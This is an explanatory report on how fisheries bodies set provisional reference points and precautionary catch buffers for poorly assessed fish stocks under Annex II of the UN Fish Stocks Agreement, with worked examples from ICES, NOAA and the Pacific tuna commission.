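# Provisional reference points for fish stocks with poor or no data, and whether AI capability thresholds could be set the same way

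## Fish stocks, reference points and missing data

Fisheries managers judge a fish population against reference points, which are agreed values, usually for the population's size or the rate at which people fish it. Each marks either a state managers want or one they must avoid. Reference points normally come from a scientific assessment of the population. A large share of the world's fisheries have not been assessed, often because nobody has collected the data, but managers still have to decide how much fishing to allow. In these cases, managers set provisional reference points using whatever information they have and revise them as it improves, as an annex to the United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement tells States to do.

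The Agreement covers straddling stocks, which occur both in a coastal State's waters and on the high seas beyond them, and highly migratory stocks such as tuna. States adopted it in 1995 and it entered into force on 11 December 2001, according to Swan's *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement*, a guide the UN published in 2024.

### What makes a stock grow or shrink

A stock is a population of one fish species that managers treat as a unit. Drawing its boundary takes judgement, and the boundary can change. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has monitored the world's stocks since the 1970s, and until recently it counted twelve stocks of European hake as one, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026).

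Scientists measure a stock by its biomass (B), the total weight of its fish or sometimes of only the spawning adults. Biomass rises when young fish grow large enough to join the stock (recruitment) and when fish already in it gain weight. It falls when fish die of predation, disease or old age, and when boats catch them.

Natural mortality (M) is the rate of death from everything except fishing, and fishing mortality (F) is the rate of death from fishing. Their sum is total mortality, Z = F + M. These rates apply continuously as the number of fish falls, so they differ from the percentage that dies in a year. With M at 0.2 and no fishing, about 18% of the fish die in a year. If F is also 0.2, Z is 0.4 and about 33% die.

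A stock's surplus production is the biomass it would gain in a year if nobody fished, which equals recruitment plus growth minus natural deaths. A catch equal to the surplus leaves biomass unchanged. Manuel Barange, who heads FAO's fisheries work, compared fish stocks to a bank deposit in UN News (2025), saying that fleets are taking out more than the interest and so running down the deposit.

How much interest the stock pays depends on its size. In an unfished stock, food and space are short, fish grow slowly and few of the young survive, so gains only just replace deaths and the surplus is nil. A very small stock has plenty of food per fish but few spawners, and the surplus is small again. It peaks somewhere in between. The simplest formal version is the Schaefer model:

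surplus production = r × B × (1 − B/K)

Here K is the biomass at which an unfished stock settles, and r is its growth rate when fish are scarce. An imaginary stock with K = 100,000 tonnes and r = 0.4 has no surplus at 100,000 tonnes. Its surplus is 6,400 tonnes a year at 80,000 tonnes, 10,000 at 50,000, and 6,400 again at 20,000.

The top of that curve, 10,000 tonnes, is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). The biomass that produces it, B<sub>MSY</sub>, is 50,000 tonnes, half of K. The fishing mortality that holds the stock there, F<sub>MSY</sub>, is 10,000 divided by 50,000, or 0.2. FAO classifies a stock as overfished if its biomass is below 80% of B<sub>MSY</sub>, underfished if it is above 120%, and "maximally sustainably fished" in between (Sharma, 2023, *The state of world fishery resources*). The imaginary stock would be overfished below 40,000 tonnes.

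### Why the peak makes a poor target

The fishery commissions of the 1960s and 1970s aimed for maximum sustainable yield (MSY), and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea requires coastal States to keep stocks at levels that can produce it. Managing for MSY had poor results, which Caddy and Mahon (1995) reviewed in *Reference points for fisheries management*, a paper that began as a background document for the UN conference that negotiated the Fish Stocks Agreement.

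Suppose the imaginary stock's biomass has fallen to 40,000 tonnes and managers still allow a catch of 10,000. The surplus is now 9,600, so the stock loses 400 tonnes in the first year. The surplus then shrinks and the losses grow each year, and after a little over twenty years no fish are left. A few years of poor recruitment can push a stock onto this path even if it started at B<sub>MSY</sub>. Scientists also don't usually know where the curve peaks. According to FAO's *The development and diversity of reference points*, the MSY chapter of the 1995 paper, it would be unusual to locate the fishing effort that yields MSY to better than plus or minus 20%. The shape of the curve becomes clear only after the fleet has fished past the peak.

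Allowing too much fishing is also a worse mistake than allowing too little. Too much fishing reduces biomass until catches near MSY are impossible, and rebuilding the stock then means years of small catches, while too little loses some catch but leaves the fish in the sea. FAO's *Use of reference points for stock status classification* (2026) cites a 1998 modelling exercise over 600 combinations of life-history traits, in which fishing at 75% of F<sub>MSY</sub> still produced between 95% and 99% of MSY. On the Schaefer curve above, the same cut leaves 94%. The models in that exercise left out random variation between years, so the figures are long-run averages under steady conditions. Random variation strengthens the argument for fishing below F<sub>MSY</sub>, because a run of bad years can then shrink a stock by chance alone.

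*Review of the state of world marine fishery resources* (Sharma 2025), a set of slides about FAO's latest global review, argues against holding every stock at or above its maximum sustainable yield (MSY) level. Sharma's reasoning is that managers cannot precisely control a fluctuating population, so this goal would reduce yield and conflict with food security. How much catch to give up for safety is a choice about acceptable risk, and Caddy and Mahon thought the resulting numbers would inevitably be somewhat arbitrary.

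### Limits, targets and harvest control rules

Experience with MSY led scientists to separate two uses of a reference point. A target reference point marks the state managers aim for, while a limit reference point marks a state to avoid, and managers should respond if a stock reaches it. Caddy and Mahon concluded that MSY, formerly a target, might serve better as a limit.

Limits on biomass usually protect recruitment. ICES, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which gives scientific advice on North Atlantic fisheries, sets its main limit at the spawning biomass below which recruitment starts to decline. To find that point in the data, scientists need years when the stock was below it and years when it was above it, and most records do not contain both. According to FAO in the 2026 paper, an ICES workshop reviewed 77 of its data-rich stocks and found that only 14% had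 a limit estimated directly. For 41%, ICES had used the lowest spawning biomass on record.

ICES then sets a buffer to allow for error in the assessment, multiplying the limit by e<sup>1.645σ</sup>, where σ is the size of that error. If σ is right, a stock estimated to be exactly at the buffer has about a 5% chance of really being below the limit. ICES usually uses σ = 0.2, which the FAO paper calls fairly low, so the buffer is 1.4 times the limit.

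Even the reference points of well-studied stocks depend a good deal on convention. The 1995 FAO chapter defines a reference point as a "conventional value" derived from technical analysis. It goes further, claiming that a clear and indisputable basis for action matters more than a precise one. Provisional reference points therefore seem less exceptional than their name suggests.

A harvest control rule connects reference points to decisions through an agreed formula that sets the permitted catch or fishing rate according to the state of the stock. Caddy and Mahon wanted the response at a limit to be automatic, with fishers agreeing to it beforehand, so that nobody has to negotiate while the stock is falling. For the imaginary stock, a rule might allow F = 0.15 when biomass is at least 40,000 tonnes. Below that, F would fall in a straight line to zero at a limit of 20,000 tonnes, and the fishery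 would stay closed while biomass was under the limit.

| Biomass (tonnes) | Permitted F | Permitted catch (tonnes) | Surplus production (tonnes) | Change in stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.15 | 9,000 | 9,600 | +600 |
| 40,000 | 0.15 | 6,000 | 9,600 | +3,600 |
| 30,000 | 0.075 | 2,250 | 8,400 | +6,150 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 6,400 | +6,400 |

As the stock falls by a quarter, from 40,000 to 30,000 tonnes, the catch falls by more than 60%. This leaves most of the surplus in the water, so the stock recovers.

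### What a full assessment needs

Anyone applying that rule needs an estimate of biomass in tonnes, and fish are hard to count. *Drivers and rates of stock assessments in the United States* (Neubauer, Thorson and colleagues, 2018) defines a full assessment as one that models how the population changes and fits the model to an index of abundance, to the ages or lengths of the fish, or to both. The model must also yield a yearly series of biomass or fishing rates, with benchmarks to compare the series against.

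A scientific survey that tows the same net in the same way every year gives only a relative index. It might show, for example, that hauls weigh half what they did ten years ago. The catch history makes it possible to convert that index into tonnes. If boats took 30,000 tonnes over those ten years, and recruitment and growth roughly balanced natural deaths, the stock must have started at about 60,000 tonnes. (A real model estimates the surplus production instead of assuming that balance.) The ages of the fish give the death rate. If each age group is two-thirds as numerous as the group a year younger, and recruitment has been steady, then the total death rate, Z, is about 0.4 a year. Subtracting the natural death rate, M, leaves the death rate from fishing, F, but M is itself often an assumption.

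A short record makes reference points harder to estimate. So does a long record during which the stock hardly changed, because the data then show only one point on the curve.

Money also has a large influence on which stocks are assessed. Neubauer and colleagues followed 569 US coastal stocks up to 2013 and found that the tonnage landed and the price paid at the dock were the main influences on how soon a stock was first assessed. Larger-bodied species also tended to be assessed sooner. Repeat assessments take staff time that could go to new stocks, and US scientists reassessed Pacific hake every year from 1982 to 2016. Barange told Mongabay that setting up management for low-value stocks such as Senegalese sardinella would be "financially crippling". In the tropics, data on the ages of fish are also often missing or too laborious to collect.

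Mixed catches make the shortage of data worse. A trawl aimed at a valuable species also brings up others, and few people keep good records of this bycatch. The 2025 report of ICES's *Working Group on the Assessment of Demersal Stocks in the North Sea* lists brill, lemon sole, dab, flounder and turbot among its data-limited stocks and describes these stocks as mainly bycatch.

Some catch records exist but are wrong. *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing* (Agnew, Pearce and colleagues, 2009) put illegal and unreported catches at between 11 and 26 million tonnes a year, and estimated that total catches in West Africa were 40% higher than reported ones. Those figures are old, and the wide range suggests how poorly these catches are observed. Catches can also be overreported. *Troubled Waters*, a 2004 feature on the world's fisheries, described Chinese officials who inflated catch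 figures to seek promotion. In an assessment, bad catch data distort the estimates of both F and biomass, and biomass more, according to a European Commission staff document that the Council of the EU published in 2026.

### How many stocks lack one

The share of stocks that lack data depends on what one counts. ICES reported in its 2022 technical guidance that it advised on more than 250 fish and shellfish stocks in the North Atlantic, one of the most closely studied seas in the world. More than 60% were data-limited, meaning that they had no full analytical assessment, reference points or short-term forecast. Of the 569 US stocks that Neubauer and colleagues examined, 211 (37%) had ever had a full assessment. For 28 of those, scientists had since fallen back on simpler methods or reviewers had rejected the latest assessment. The US government had still estimated overfishing limits for the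 vast majority of fishes in its management plans, mostly by methods that estimate neither the fishing rate nor the abundance of the stock.

FAO's 2025 review sorted 2,570 stocks worldwide into three tiers: those with a reliable formal assessment, those with catch data and some supporting information from which a simple model can infer their status, and those that experts judge from whatever evidence there is. Sharma's slides give shares of 59%, 22% and 19%. If these follow the order of the tiers, which fits the regional counts he showed, about four in ten of the stocks, or roughly 1,050, lack a reliable formal assessment.

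But the list includes only stocks that somebody knows something about. Sharma wrote in 2023 that the older list of about 500 stocks accounted for some 70% of the world's catch. The 2026 edition lists 2,665 stocks but still covers around 70% of global fisheries. Barange attributed most of the increase in the number of stocks to splitting up ones that FAO had formerly lumped together. According to Sharma's slides, 36.5% of landings in the northwest Pacific and 32.4% in the eastern Indian Ocean were unassessed.

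Estimates that try to cover all fisheries are bleaker. *Exploitation rates of two benthic resources across management regimes in central Chile* (2017) cites earlier work estimating that about 20% of the world's fisheries are assessed and that the other 80% supply 60% of reported landings. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, attribute over half of the marine catch to assessed stocks. The landings figures differ, but in both papers a minority of stocks supplies a disproportionate share of the fish. More than 91% of assessed tuna stocks, for example, are at sustainable levels, but FAO's 2026 report describes many small tuna stocks as "severely data-limited", as Wyke (2026) noted in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*.

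It is hard to say whether unassessed stocks are in worse condition than assessed ones. The studies that the Chilean paper draws on suggest that 64% of unassessed stocks are overexploited. In the eastern Indian Ocean, however, FAO's figures put the sustainable share at 64% of formally assessed stocks and 90% of those whose status was inferred with a simple model. On his slide, Sharma marks the overall figure for the region as biased high and cites surveys off Myanmar as evidence of the real situation.

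## What Annex II, paragraph 6 requires

Annex II, paragraph 6 of the Fish Stocks Agreement applies when the information for determining a fishery's reference points is "poor or absent" (United Nations, 1995). In that case, provisional reference points "shall be set", and they "may be established by analogy to similar and better-known stocks". The fishery must also be "subject to enhanced monitoring" so that the provisional points can be revised "as improved information becomes available".

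The Agreement mainly covers the high seas, but article 3 also applies article 6, which gives the annex effect, to the same stocks inside coastal States' own waters.

### Setting, borrowing and monitoring

In a treaty, "shall" creates a duty and "may" gives permission. States must therefore set provisional points and monitor the fishery, and they may set the points by analogy. The rule applies when information for determining reference points is lacking, even if people know a good deal else about the fish. A fishery with perfect catch records can still fall under it, because catches alone don't show how big the stock is or at what size its surplus production peaks.

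Article 6(2) does not let managers of such a fishery wait for better data before acting. It requires States to be more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate, and they may not use a lack of adequate scientific information as a reason for postponing measures. Managers may still close the fishery until somebody assesses it, but article 6 does not make closure the default. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reported on the talks as they took place, noted that the negotiating text of March 1994 left out moratoria, as States with distant-water fleets wanted. A provisional reference point lets fishing continue under a limit while the data come in.

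Paragraph 6 mentions only analogy, but the word "may" leaves room for other methods, and in practice scientists have also used rules of thumb. *The Precautionary Approach to Fisheries and Its Implications for Fishery Research, Technology*, an FAO review paper from about the same time, contains an early one. It starts from an old approximation that F<sub>MSY</sub> is close to natural mortality, M, and suggests that fishing mortality should never exceed a quarter of M when there are no data. If the imaginary stock from the previous section has an M of 0.2, the cap is 0.05. Fished at that rate, the stock would settle at a biomass of 87,500 tonnes and yield 4,375 tonnes a year, less than half the maximum.

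The paper argues for this cap over an earlier proposal to limit catches to 1% of the original biomass. The 1% limit could be too high for some very long-lived species, and hard to justify for short-lived tropical fish that might sustain catches of 30–50% of their unfished biomass. A cap tied to M adjusts to both, but it requires a value for M, which for a poorly known stock may have to come from a better-known one.

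"Enhanced" monitoring presumably means more than Annex I already requires. Under Annex I, States must collect catch and effort by fleet, total catches of target and other species, discards, and fishing positions, as well as lengths, ages and survey data "where appropriate". Enhanced monitoring could perhaps make the conditional items compulsory or put observers on more trips. More catch totals of the same kind would hardly be enough, since the purpose is to allow the provisional reference points to be revised.

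The wording on revision is weaker. For stocks whose status is "of concern", article 6(5) requires closer monitoring and adds that States "shall revise those measures regularly". Paragraph 6 of the annex requires only that monitoring make revision possible. Still, article 6(3)(b) requires States to determine reference points from the best scientific information available, and a State that kept an old provisional value after better data arrived would struggle to comply with it. The duty to revise is therefore indirect and begins only once somebody has the better information.

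The scientists who did the preparatory work expected all reference points to be revised. Andrew Rosenberg of the United States chaired a working group on reference points from 21 to 23 March 1994 (United Nations, 1994). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that participants thought reference points needed updating as data and technology improved, and did not want to enshrine them as States had enshrined MSY. FAO's review paper also warns against "chiselling them in marble".

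### What happens when a stock crosses a provisional point

Article 6(4) requires States to take measures to keep a stock that is approaching a reference point from going past it. If it does, they must "without delay" take the action they chose beforehand. Paragraph 4 of the annex also requires reference points to trigger pre-agreed action. Neither provision exempts provisional points, so exceeding a limit borrowed from another stock should lead to catch cuts just as firmly as exceeding one from a full assessment.

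Paragraph 6 ties revision of a provisional reference point to improved information, and a breach alone provides none. Fishers may rightly object that a breach could mean the point is wrong, and revision exists for such cases. But if managers could answer each breach by moving the point, it wouldn't constrain anyone.

Paragraph 5 is harder to satisfy. Management must keep the risk of crossing a limit "very low", and targets must not be exceeded on average. The annex gives no figure for "very low", and calculating a risk requires an estimate of the error, which is usually missing when data are poor. Suppose the imaginary stock has a biomass limit of 20,000 tonnes, and managers use the ICES buffer that keeps the risk at about 5%. With an error (σ) of 0.2, the buffer is about 27,800 tonnes. With an error of 0.6, it is about 53,700 tonnes, so even a healthy stock at the 50,000 tonnes that produce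 the maximum yield would set off the warning. FAO's review paper calls it paradoxical that warning levels may be unusable where managers need them most, because with scarce data the margins of error are too wide to tell one reference point from another.

Paragraph 7 comes closest to setting a numerical standard in the annex. It says F<sub>MSY</sub> should be the "minimum standard" for limits, so states can set a limit on the fishing rate below F<sub>MSY</sub> but not above it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin called this a significant step forward in its summary of the August 1995 outcome. Nobody knows F<sub>MSY</sub> for a poorly known stock, so the provisional limit has to be set at a guess of that rate or at a lower one, and article 6(2) is a reason to guess low.

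### Borrowed points and stock-specific points

Under paragraph 3 of the annex, reference points should be specific to each stock and reflect its reproductive capacity, its resilience, how people fish it, other causes of death and the main uncertainties. Article 6(3)(b) also requires "stock-specific reference points". A value taken from a different stock seems to be the opposite of stock-specific.

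Paragraph 6 can be read as an exception to the requirement that reference points be stock-specific. A State could then use a borrowed value until monitoring makes the stock's own value possible, and only then would the requirement apply in full. Alternatively, a borrowed value may count as stock-specific if scientists have adjusted it to the stock in question. On that reading, it would be a mistake to copy a neighbouring stock's figure unchanged or to use one value for a whole group of species.

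The alternative reading seems better to me as a matter of drafting, because it gives "similar" some content by making the factors in paragraph 3 a checklist for choosing the comparison stock. It also requires more data. Scientists can learn how long a fish lives and when it matures from a modest sample, but they usually need a long record to learn how quickly a stock rebounds after heavy fishing, and they lack that record for poorly studied stocks.

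### How binding the annex is

The title of Annex II begins with the word "Guidelines", and this has left room for two views of how far it binds States.

The argument that the annex is binding rests on article 6(3)(b), under which States "shall" apply the guidelines, and on article 48, which makes the annexes an integral part of the Agreement. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin interpreted article 6 this way in 1995. The drafting history also supports this reading. In March 1994 the annex had five paragraphs, which the Bulletin described as watered down from the working group's text. That August its title was still "suggested guidelines", and the Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 August 1994* (1994) complained that the annex merely suggested States might introduce reference points. In the Agreement as adopted, the title no longer includes "suggested", and paragraph 6 uses "shall" twice.

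On the other view, applying a guideline means taking guidance from it. Paragraph 1 of the annex describes a reference point as something managers can use "as a guide", and paragraphs 2 and 3 use "should". Article 48 also lets a meeting of States Parties revise an annex by consensus, on scientific and technical grounds, without the ratifications that other amendments need. That procedure suits technical advice better than hard obligations. India, Indonesia and the conference chairman also admitted in August 1994 that they did not fully understand parts of the text, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Guidelines for Applying Precautionary Reference Points*. Negotiators had almost another year to work on it, so this is weak evidence about the final version.

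The view that the annex is binding is stronger, mainly because the drafters used "shall", "should" and "may" within the same short text and presumably meant different things by them. Swan's guide for the UN does not settle the question, since it disclaims any authoritative interpretation. Whether the annex is binding matters more for monitoring than for setting reference points, because article 6(3)(b) already obliges States to determine reference points, with no exception for poor data. If the annex is only guidance, the only firm duty of enhanced monitoring is in article 6(5), which applies only to stocks whose status is of concern, so a poorly known stock that nobody is worried about would not be covered.

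Annex II can bind only the States that joined the Agreement. In *The status and implementation of the Agreement for the Implementation* (2003), the UN Secretary-General noted that no regional fisheries body then consisted only of parties, so none could be said to be implicitly bound. Thirty-four States had joined by May 2003. In a voluntary survey for the same report, 22 of 28 States and regional bodies said they fully implemented the Agreement, including six of the eight respondents that were not parties. Few had replied, and the answers were the respondents' own judgements.

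### What the paragraph leaves open

FAO worked on the same problems while States were negotiating. With Sweden, it held a scientific meeting at Lysekil from 6 to 13 June 1995, a few weeks before the conference's final session. The meeting produced guidelines that FAO (1995) published and later reissued as *Precautionary approach to capture fisheries and species introductions*. They propose a definition of the precautionary approach, discuss who should bear the burden of proof, and set out how to manage fisheries and do research under uncertainty. The guidelines and the review paper are advice, so they can help with the gaps in paragraph 6 but cannot legally close them.

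Paragraph 6 does not specify who decides that information is poor. Other articles assign the decision to States, acting through regional bodies with scientific advice, but include no test for making it. Members may well disagree, since a State with a large fleet has reason to call the data good enough to support a generous limit. If a body decides by consensus, a single member can hold up a finding that information is poor. FAO's review paper recommends replacing consensus with voting wherever possible.

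The degree of caution is also open, since Article 6(2) requires States to be "more cautious" without specifying how much. Under the FAO guidelines, the right interpretation may differ between small-scale and highly capitalised fleets, and between a fishery in its early stages and one that is obviously overexploited. The review paper warns that unnecessarily strict and costly rules could deter authorities from applying precaution and discredit it with the industry.

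The annex makes improved information the only trigger for revision and sets no review date. The review paper recommends reassessing reference points periodically. It also recommends that management plans specify which data to collect and how precise they must be, which would at least let an outsider see whether the monitoring is on course.

The annex does not say what happens if monitoring never improves. A provisional point does not expire or tighten with age, so one set in 1996 could lawfully still be in use today. This is most likely where money is short. Almost all respondents to the 2003 UN survey said that data coverage and assessment quality could be better, and for developing coastal States the main reason was lack of capacity. The Agreement makes allowance for this. Article 3(3) requires States to give due consideration to developing countries' capacities in their own waters, and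 Annex I calls for training, money and technical help with data collection. The allowance is fair, but it also makes the monitoring duty weakest where provisional points are most likely to go unrevised.

### Other temporary measures in the Agreement

Several other provisions deal with temporary or cautious action, and it is easy to confuse them with paragraph 6.

| Provision | When it applies | What States do | When it ends |
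|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional reference points (Annex II, paragraph 6) | Information for determining reference points is poor or absent | Set a value to judge the stock against, and monitor more closely | No date; revision follows better information |
| Cautious measures (article 6(6)) | The fishery is new or exploratory | Adopt measures such as catch and effort limits as soon as possible | When data allow an assessment of the fishery's impact |
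| Emergency measures (article 6(7)) | A natural event badly harms a stock, or fishing seriously threatens it | Restrict fishing on an emergency basis | Temporary, with no set length |
| Provisional arrangements (article 7(5)) | States have not agreed on compatible measures for the high seas and national waters | Make every effort to agree on practical interim arrangements; otherwise a State may ask a court or tribunal for provisional measures | When States reach agreement or settle the dispute |

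A reference point is a standard for measurement, whereas cautious and emergency measures restrict fishing directly. A State can limit the catch in a new fishery without having a reference point. Article 7(5) deals with disagreement and may apply even to a well-studied stock. Unlike Annex II, paragraph 6, Article 6(6) requires the cautious measures to stay in force until there are enough data for an assessment, so a State that neglects data collection remains under the limits.

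### Three examples

The paragraph clearly applies to a stock for which the only data are catch records, and States could borrow a limit on the fishing rate, say 0.2, from a similar stock. But they couldn't tell whether the fishery was exceeding it. A catch of 6,000 tonnes is a rate of 0.1 if the biomass is 60,000 tonnes and 0.3 if it is 20,000. To be useful, the provisional reference point has to be based on something managers can measure, or the monitoring has to supply the missing quantity. Recording fishing effort as well as catch would be a start, because a falling catch per day of fishing can indicate a shrinking stock.

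It is less clear whether paragraph 6 covers a stock whose assessment reviewers have rejected. Plenty of data may exist, including surveys and ages, but the model built on them has failed. Paragraph 1 of the annex defines a reference point as an estimate from "an agreed scientific procedure", and after a rejection there may be no agreed procedure left. That seems enough to make the information poor, and paragraph 6 is not limited to stocks that nobody has ever assessed. Managers could keep the old points under a provisional label, although reviewers have just rejected their basis, or borrow new ones. Either way, article 6(2) is a strong argument against loosening the limit merely because the assessment failed, since fishers who disliked an assessment would otherwise gain by discrediting it.

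Paragraph 6 does not yet cover a stock that nobody has fished, because the duty applies to fisheries. Once exploratory fishing starts, both article 6(6) and paragraph 6 apply. FAO's review paper advises setting safe biological limits from the start, prohibiting large-scale development and keeping removals well below natural mortality. This is also managers' only chance to survey the stock before fishing reduces it. If survey hauls then average 50 kilograms, a limit of 20% of unfished biomass, which is often used, corresponds to hauls of 10 kilograms, so managers can apply it without knowing the biomass in tonnes.

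Strict limits make it harder to learn how a stock responds to fishing, because they hold it near one point on its surplus curve. The review paper cites research on "probing" strategies, in which managers deliberately vary the fishing to learn from the result. Article 6(6) provides for a new fishery to develop gradually, if appropriate, once an assessment exists, but the data for that assessment have to be collected while catches are kept small as a precaution.

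## When data count as poor, and how much caution that adds

The Fish Stocks Agreement doesn't define poor information or put a number on the extra caution it calls for, so fisheries bodies have had to decide both. Most sort stocks into classes by how much scientists know about them. Many then lower the permitted catch by a buffer, usually a larger one for stocks in the less-known classes.

### Six categories in the North Atlantic

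ICES began sorting its stocks this way in 2012. The table combines the account in *Adapting Simple Index-Based Catch Rules for Data-Limited Stocks* (2021), a simulation study of rules for short-lived fish, with the wording of ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities 2022* (2022).

| Category | What scientists have | What the advice aims for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full assessment with forecasts | Maximum sustainable yield |
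| 2 | An assessment with forecasts that they trust only for trends | Maximum sustainable yield |
| 3 | A survey or other index that reliably shows trends | Safe biological limits |
| 4 | A catch series good enough to approximate MSY or, for some Norway lobster stocks, an inferred abundance | Safe biological limits |
| 5 | Landings only, or a short series of catches | Safe biological limits |
| 6 | Negligible landings, or small amounts of bycatch | Safe biological limits |

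If managers have agreed a plan that ICES considers precautionary, ICES follows the plan instead.

Landings are the fish that boats bring ashore, while catches also include discards, the fish thrown back at sea. A stock with only landings data therefore needs several years of discard records to reach category 4. A survey that shows whether the stock is rising or falling moves it to category 3, where most ICES stocks were in 2014. Categories 1 and 2 require a population model and differ mainly in how far scientists trust the model's numbers. A stock can therefore change category without any new data, for example by dropping to category 3 when its model fails review.

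Category 6 differs from the others because it depends on how small the catch is, not on how well scientists know the stock. The boundaries have also changed since ICES's *Technical Guidelines* (2016), in which category 5 held only stocks with landings data. The 2022 text adds stocks with a short catch series.

### Three tiers in the United States

In November 2025 the US ocean agency, NOAA, updated its technical guidance on reference points for the first time since 1998. The new version, *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination* (Methot, Karp and colleagues, 2025), sorts stocks by the kind of model their data can support. Tier 1 stocks have a model that follows the fish by age or length. Tier 2 stocks have a surplus production model, such as the Schaefer curve, which needs a series of total catches and at least one index of relative abundance.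 Tier 3 stocks have too little data for either.

A Tier 3 stock may have only one kind of data, but US managers still have to decide both whether people are fishing it too hard (overfishing) and whether its biomass has fallen too low (overfished).

A sample of fish lengths can show whether a stock is being fished too heavily, because heavy fishing leaves few old, large fish. It can show whether the stock is depleted only if the fishery has been roughly stable for at least a generation of fish. Scientists use such samples to estimate the spawning potential ratio. In 1999 NOAA refused to let its Western Pacific council use that ratio to define an overfished stock, because it doesn't measure biomass. Methot and colleagues now recommend using it for that purpose where the stability assumption is reasonable.

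An abundance index alone cannot show overfishing, and its implications for biomass depend on the stock's condition when the survey began. A 50% fall in the index means the stock is near B<sub>MSY</sub> if it had hardly been fished before the survey, but near the level at which US managers may have to declare it overfished if it was already at B<sub>MSY</sub>.

Adding a catch record to the index moves the stock to Tier 2, and adding ages or lengths, with data on growth and maturity, can move it to Tier 1. The record must also show the stock both falling and recovering. If a tuna stock lacks such a record, Methot and colleagues suggest taking the likely growth rate from better-studied tunas, so even the assessment of a Tier 2 stock may depend on data from other tunas.

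More data do not guarantee a higher tier. In some age-structured models, each new year of data shifts the estimates for past years in the same direction, so scientists may fall back on survey trends. Labels also differ between systems, so a stock that ICES calls data-limited might count as data-moderate or even data-rich elsewhere.

### Three levels for Pacific tuna

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which manages tuna in that region, commissioned a study of possible limit reference points from three scientists at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. *Identification of candidate limit reference points for the key target species* (Preece, Hillary and Davies, 2011) proposed a hierarchy of these points based on which biological quantities scientists know.

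Steepness is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. It measures how well a stock reproduces when it is small, as the share of normal recruitment that remains when fishing has reduced spawning biomass to 20% of its unfished level. A stock with a steepness of 0.8 would still produce 80% of its usual number of young fish. MSY and its reference points change a good deal with the steepness scientists assume.

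- **Level 1:** Steepness is known reliably and precisely. The limits are F<sub>MSY</sub> and the spawning biomass that produces MSY.
- **Level 2:** Steepness is uncertain, but scientists have reasonable estimates of natural mortality, the age at maturity and the sizes of fish that the gear catches. The fishing limit then comes from the spawning potential ratio, and the biomass limit is 20% of the unfished level.
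- **Level 3:** Those estimates are poor too. The only limit is 20% of unfished spawning biomass.

Studies of growth, maturity and natural deaths could move a stock from level 3 to level 2. Level 1 is much harder to reach, because estimating steepness requires data from when the stock was very small, and good management is meant to keep stocks from getting that small.

The hierarchy doesn't clearly become more cautious as knowledge gets worse. A level 3 stock has no limit on its fishing rate, although managers normally set fishing and biomass limits in pairs. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 7 of Annex II, which treats F<sub>MSY</sub> as a minimum standard. The biomass limit may also be lower at levels 2 and 3. For the imaginary Schaefer stock from the first section, it would fall from 50,000 tonnes at level 1 to 20,000. The drop would usually be smaller for tuna, whose models tend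 to put B<sub>MSY</sub> well below half of the unfished level. But 20% of the unfished level is probably more dependable than a B<sub>MSY</sub> based on a guess at steepness.

The commission has since set the biomass limit for bigeye, skipjack and yellowfin tuna at 20% of the estimated average spawning biomass that recent years would have had without fishing (WCPFC, 2023). The limit in tonnes can therefore move as ocean conditions change. These tuna are among the most valuable fish in the region, and their biomass limit still has the form that Preece and colleagues proposed for stocks about which less is known.

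The commission has also come close to putting a number on the annex's "very low" risk. According to WCPFC's *Timeline of Harvest Strategy Development for Four Tuna Stocks in the WCPO*, it agreed in 2016 to judge whether harvest control rules are acceptable using a range of 0% to 20% for the risk of breaching the limit. The top of that range is high for a risk described as "very low".

### Turning uncertainty into a smaller catch

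Sorting a stock into a class doesn't say how much less people should catch from it. In the United States, scientists estimate an overfishing limit, which is the catch that would result from fishing the stock at the highest permitted rate. Regional fishery management councils write the fishing plans, and many of them then lower the catch with this formula:

permitted catch = overfishing limit × exp(z × σ)

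Here σ (sigma) is the uncertainty in the estimated limit on a logarithmic scale. The council chooses what chance of overfishing to accept, and z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability. For a 40% chance, z is −0.253.

The formula follows from the assumption, in the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *OFL CV Guidance Document* (2019), that the estimate is the median of a lognormal distribution. The true limit is therefore as likely to be above the estimate as below it, and as likely to be less than half the estimate as more than double it. Overfishing occurs if the permitted catch is higher than the true limit. The chance of this depends only on how many σ the catch lies below the estimate on the logarithmic scale. Choosing the distance that gives the accepted chance produces the formula.

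The table shows the permitted catch in tonnes when the estimated overfishing limit is 1,000 tonnes.

| Accepted chance of overfishing | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 45% | 939 | 882 | 778 |
| 40% | 881 | 776 | 602 |
| 30% | 769 | 592 | 350 |

In the top row, the council accepts an even chance of overfishing, so poor data don't change the catch it sets. A buffer requires both uncertainty and aversion to risk, and how averse to be is a political choice.

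The choice of σ is also partly a judgement. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council uses standard values of 60%, 100% and 150% for the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean), which correspond to σ of about 0.55, 0.83 and 1.09. The lowest value requires surveys that cover the stock's whole area over several years, precise records of discards and highly accurate landings figures. The highest is for stocks with no reliable abundance index, unreliable catch estimates and an unknown natural mortality. Bad data rule out a low σ, even with a very good model. The data for some stocks may never improve much, for instance where anglers take most of the catch.

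At a 40% accepted chance, the three values allow catches of 869, 810 and 760 tonnes, so the catch allowed with the worst data is about an eighth lower than with the best. The council's scientists derived the middle value from simulations of how accurate assessment models are, and they call the true uncertainty "essentially unknowable". A draft revision of the guidance suggests that 60% may be optimistic, citing research on how much successive assessments of the same stock disagree. It makes 100% the default minimum for stocks that don't meet the criteria for 60%.

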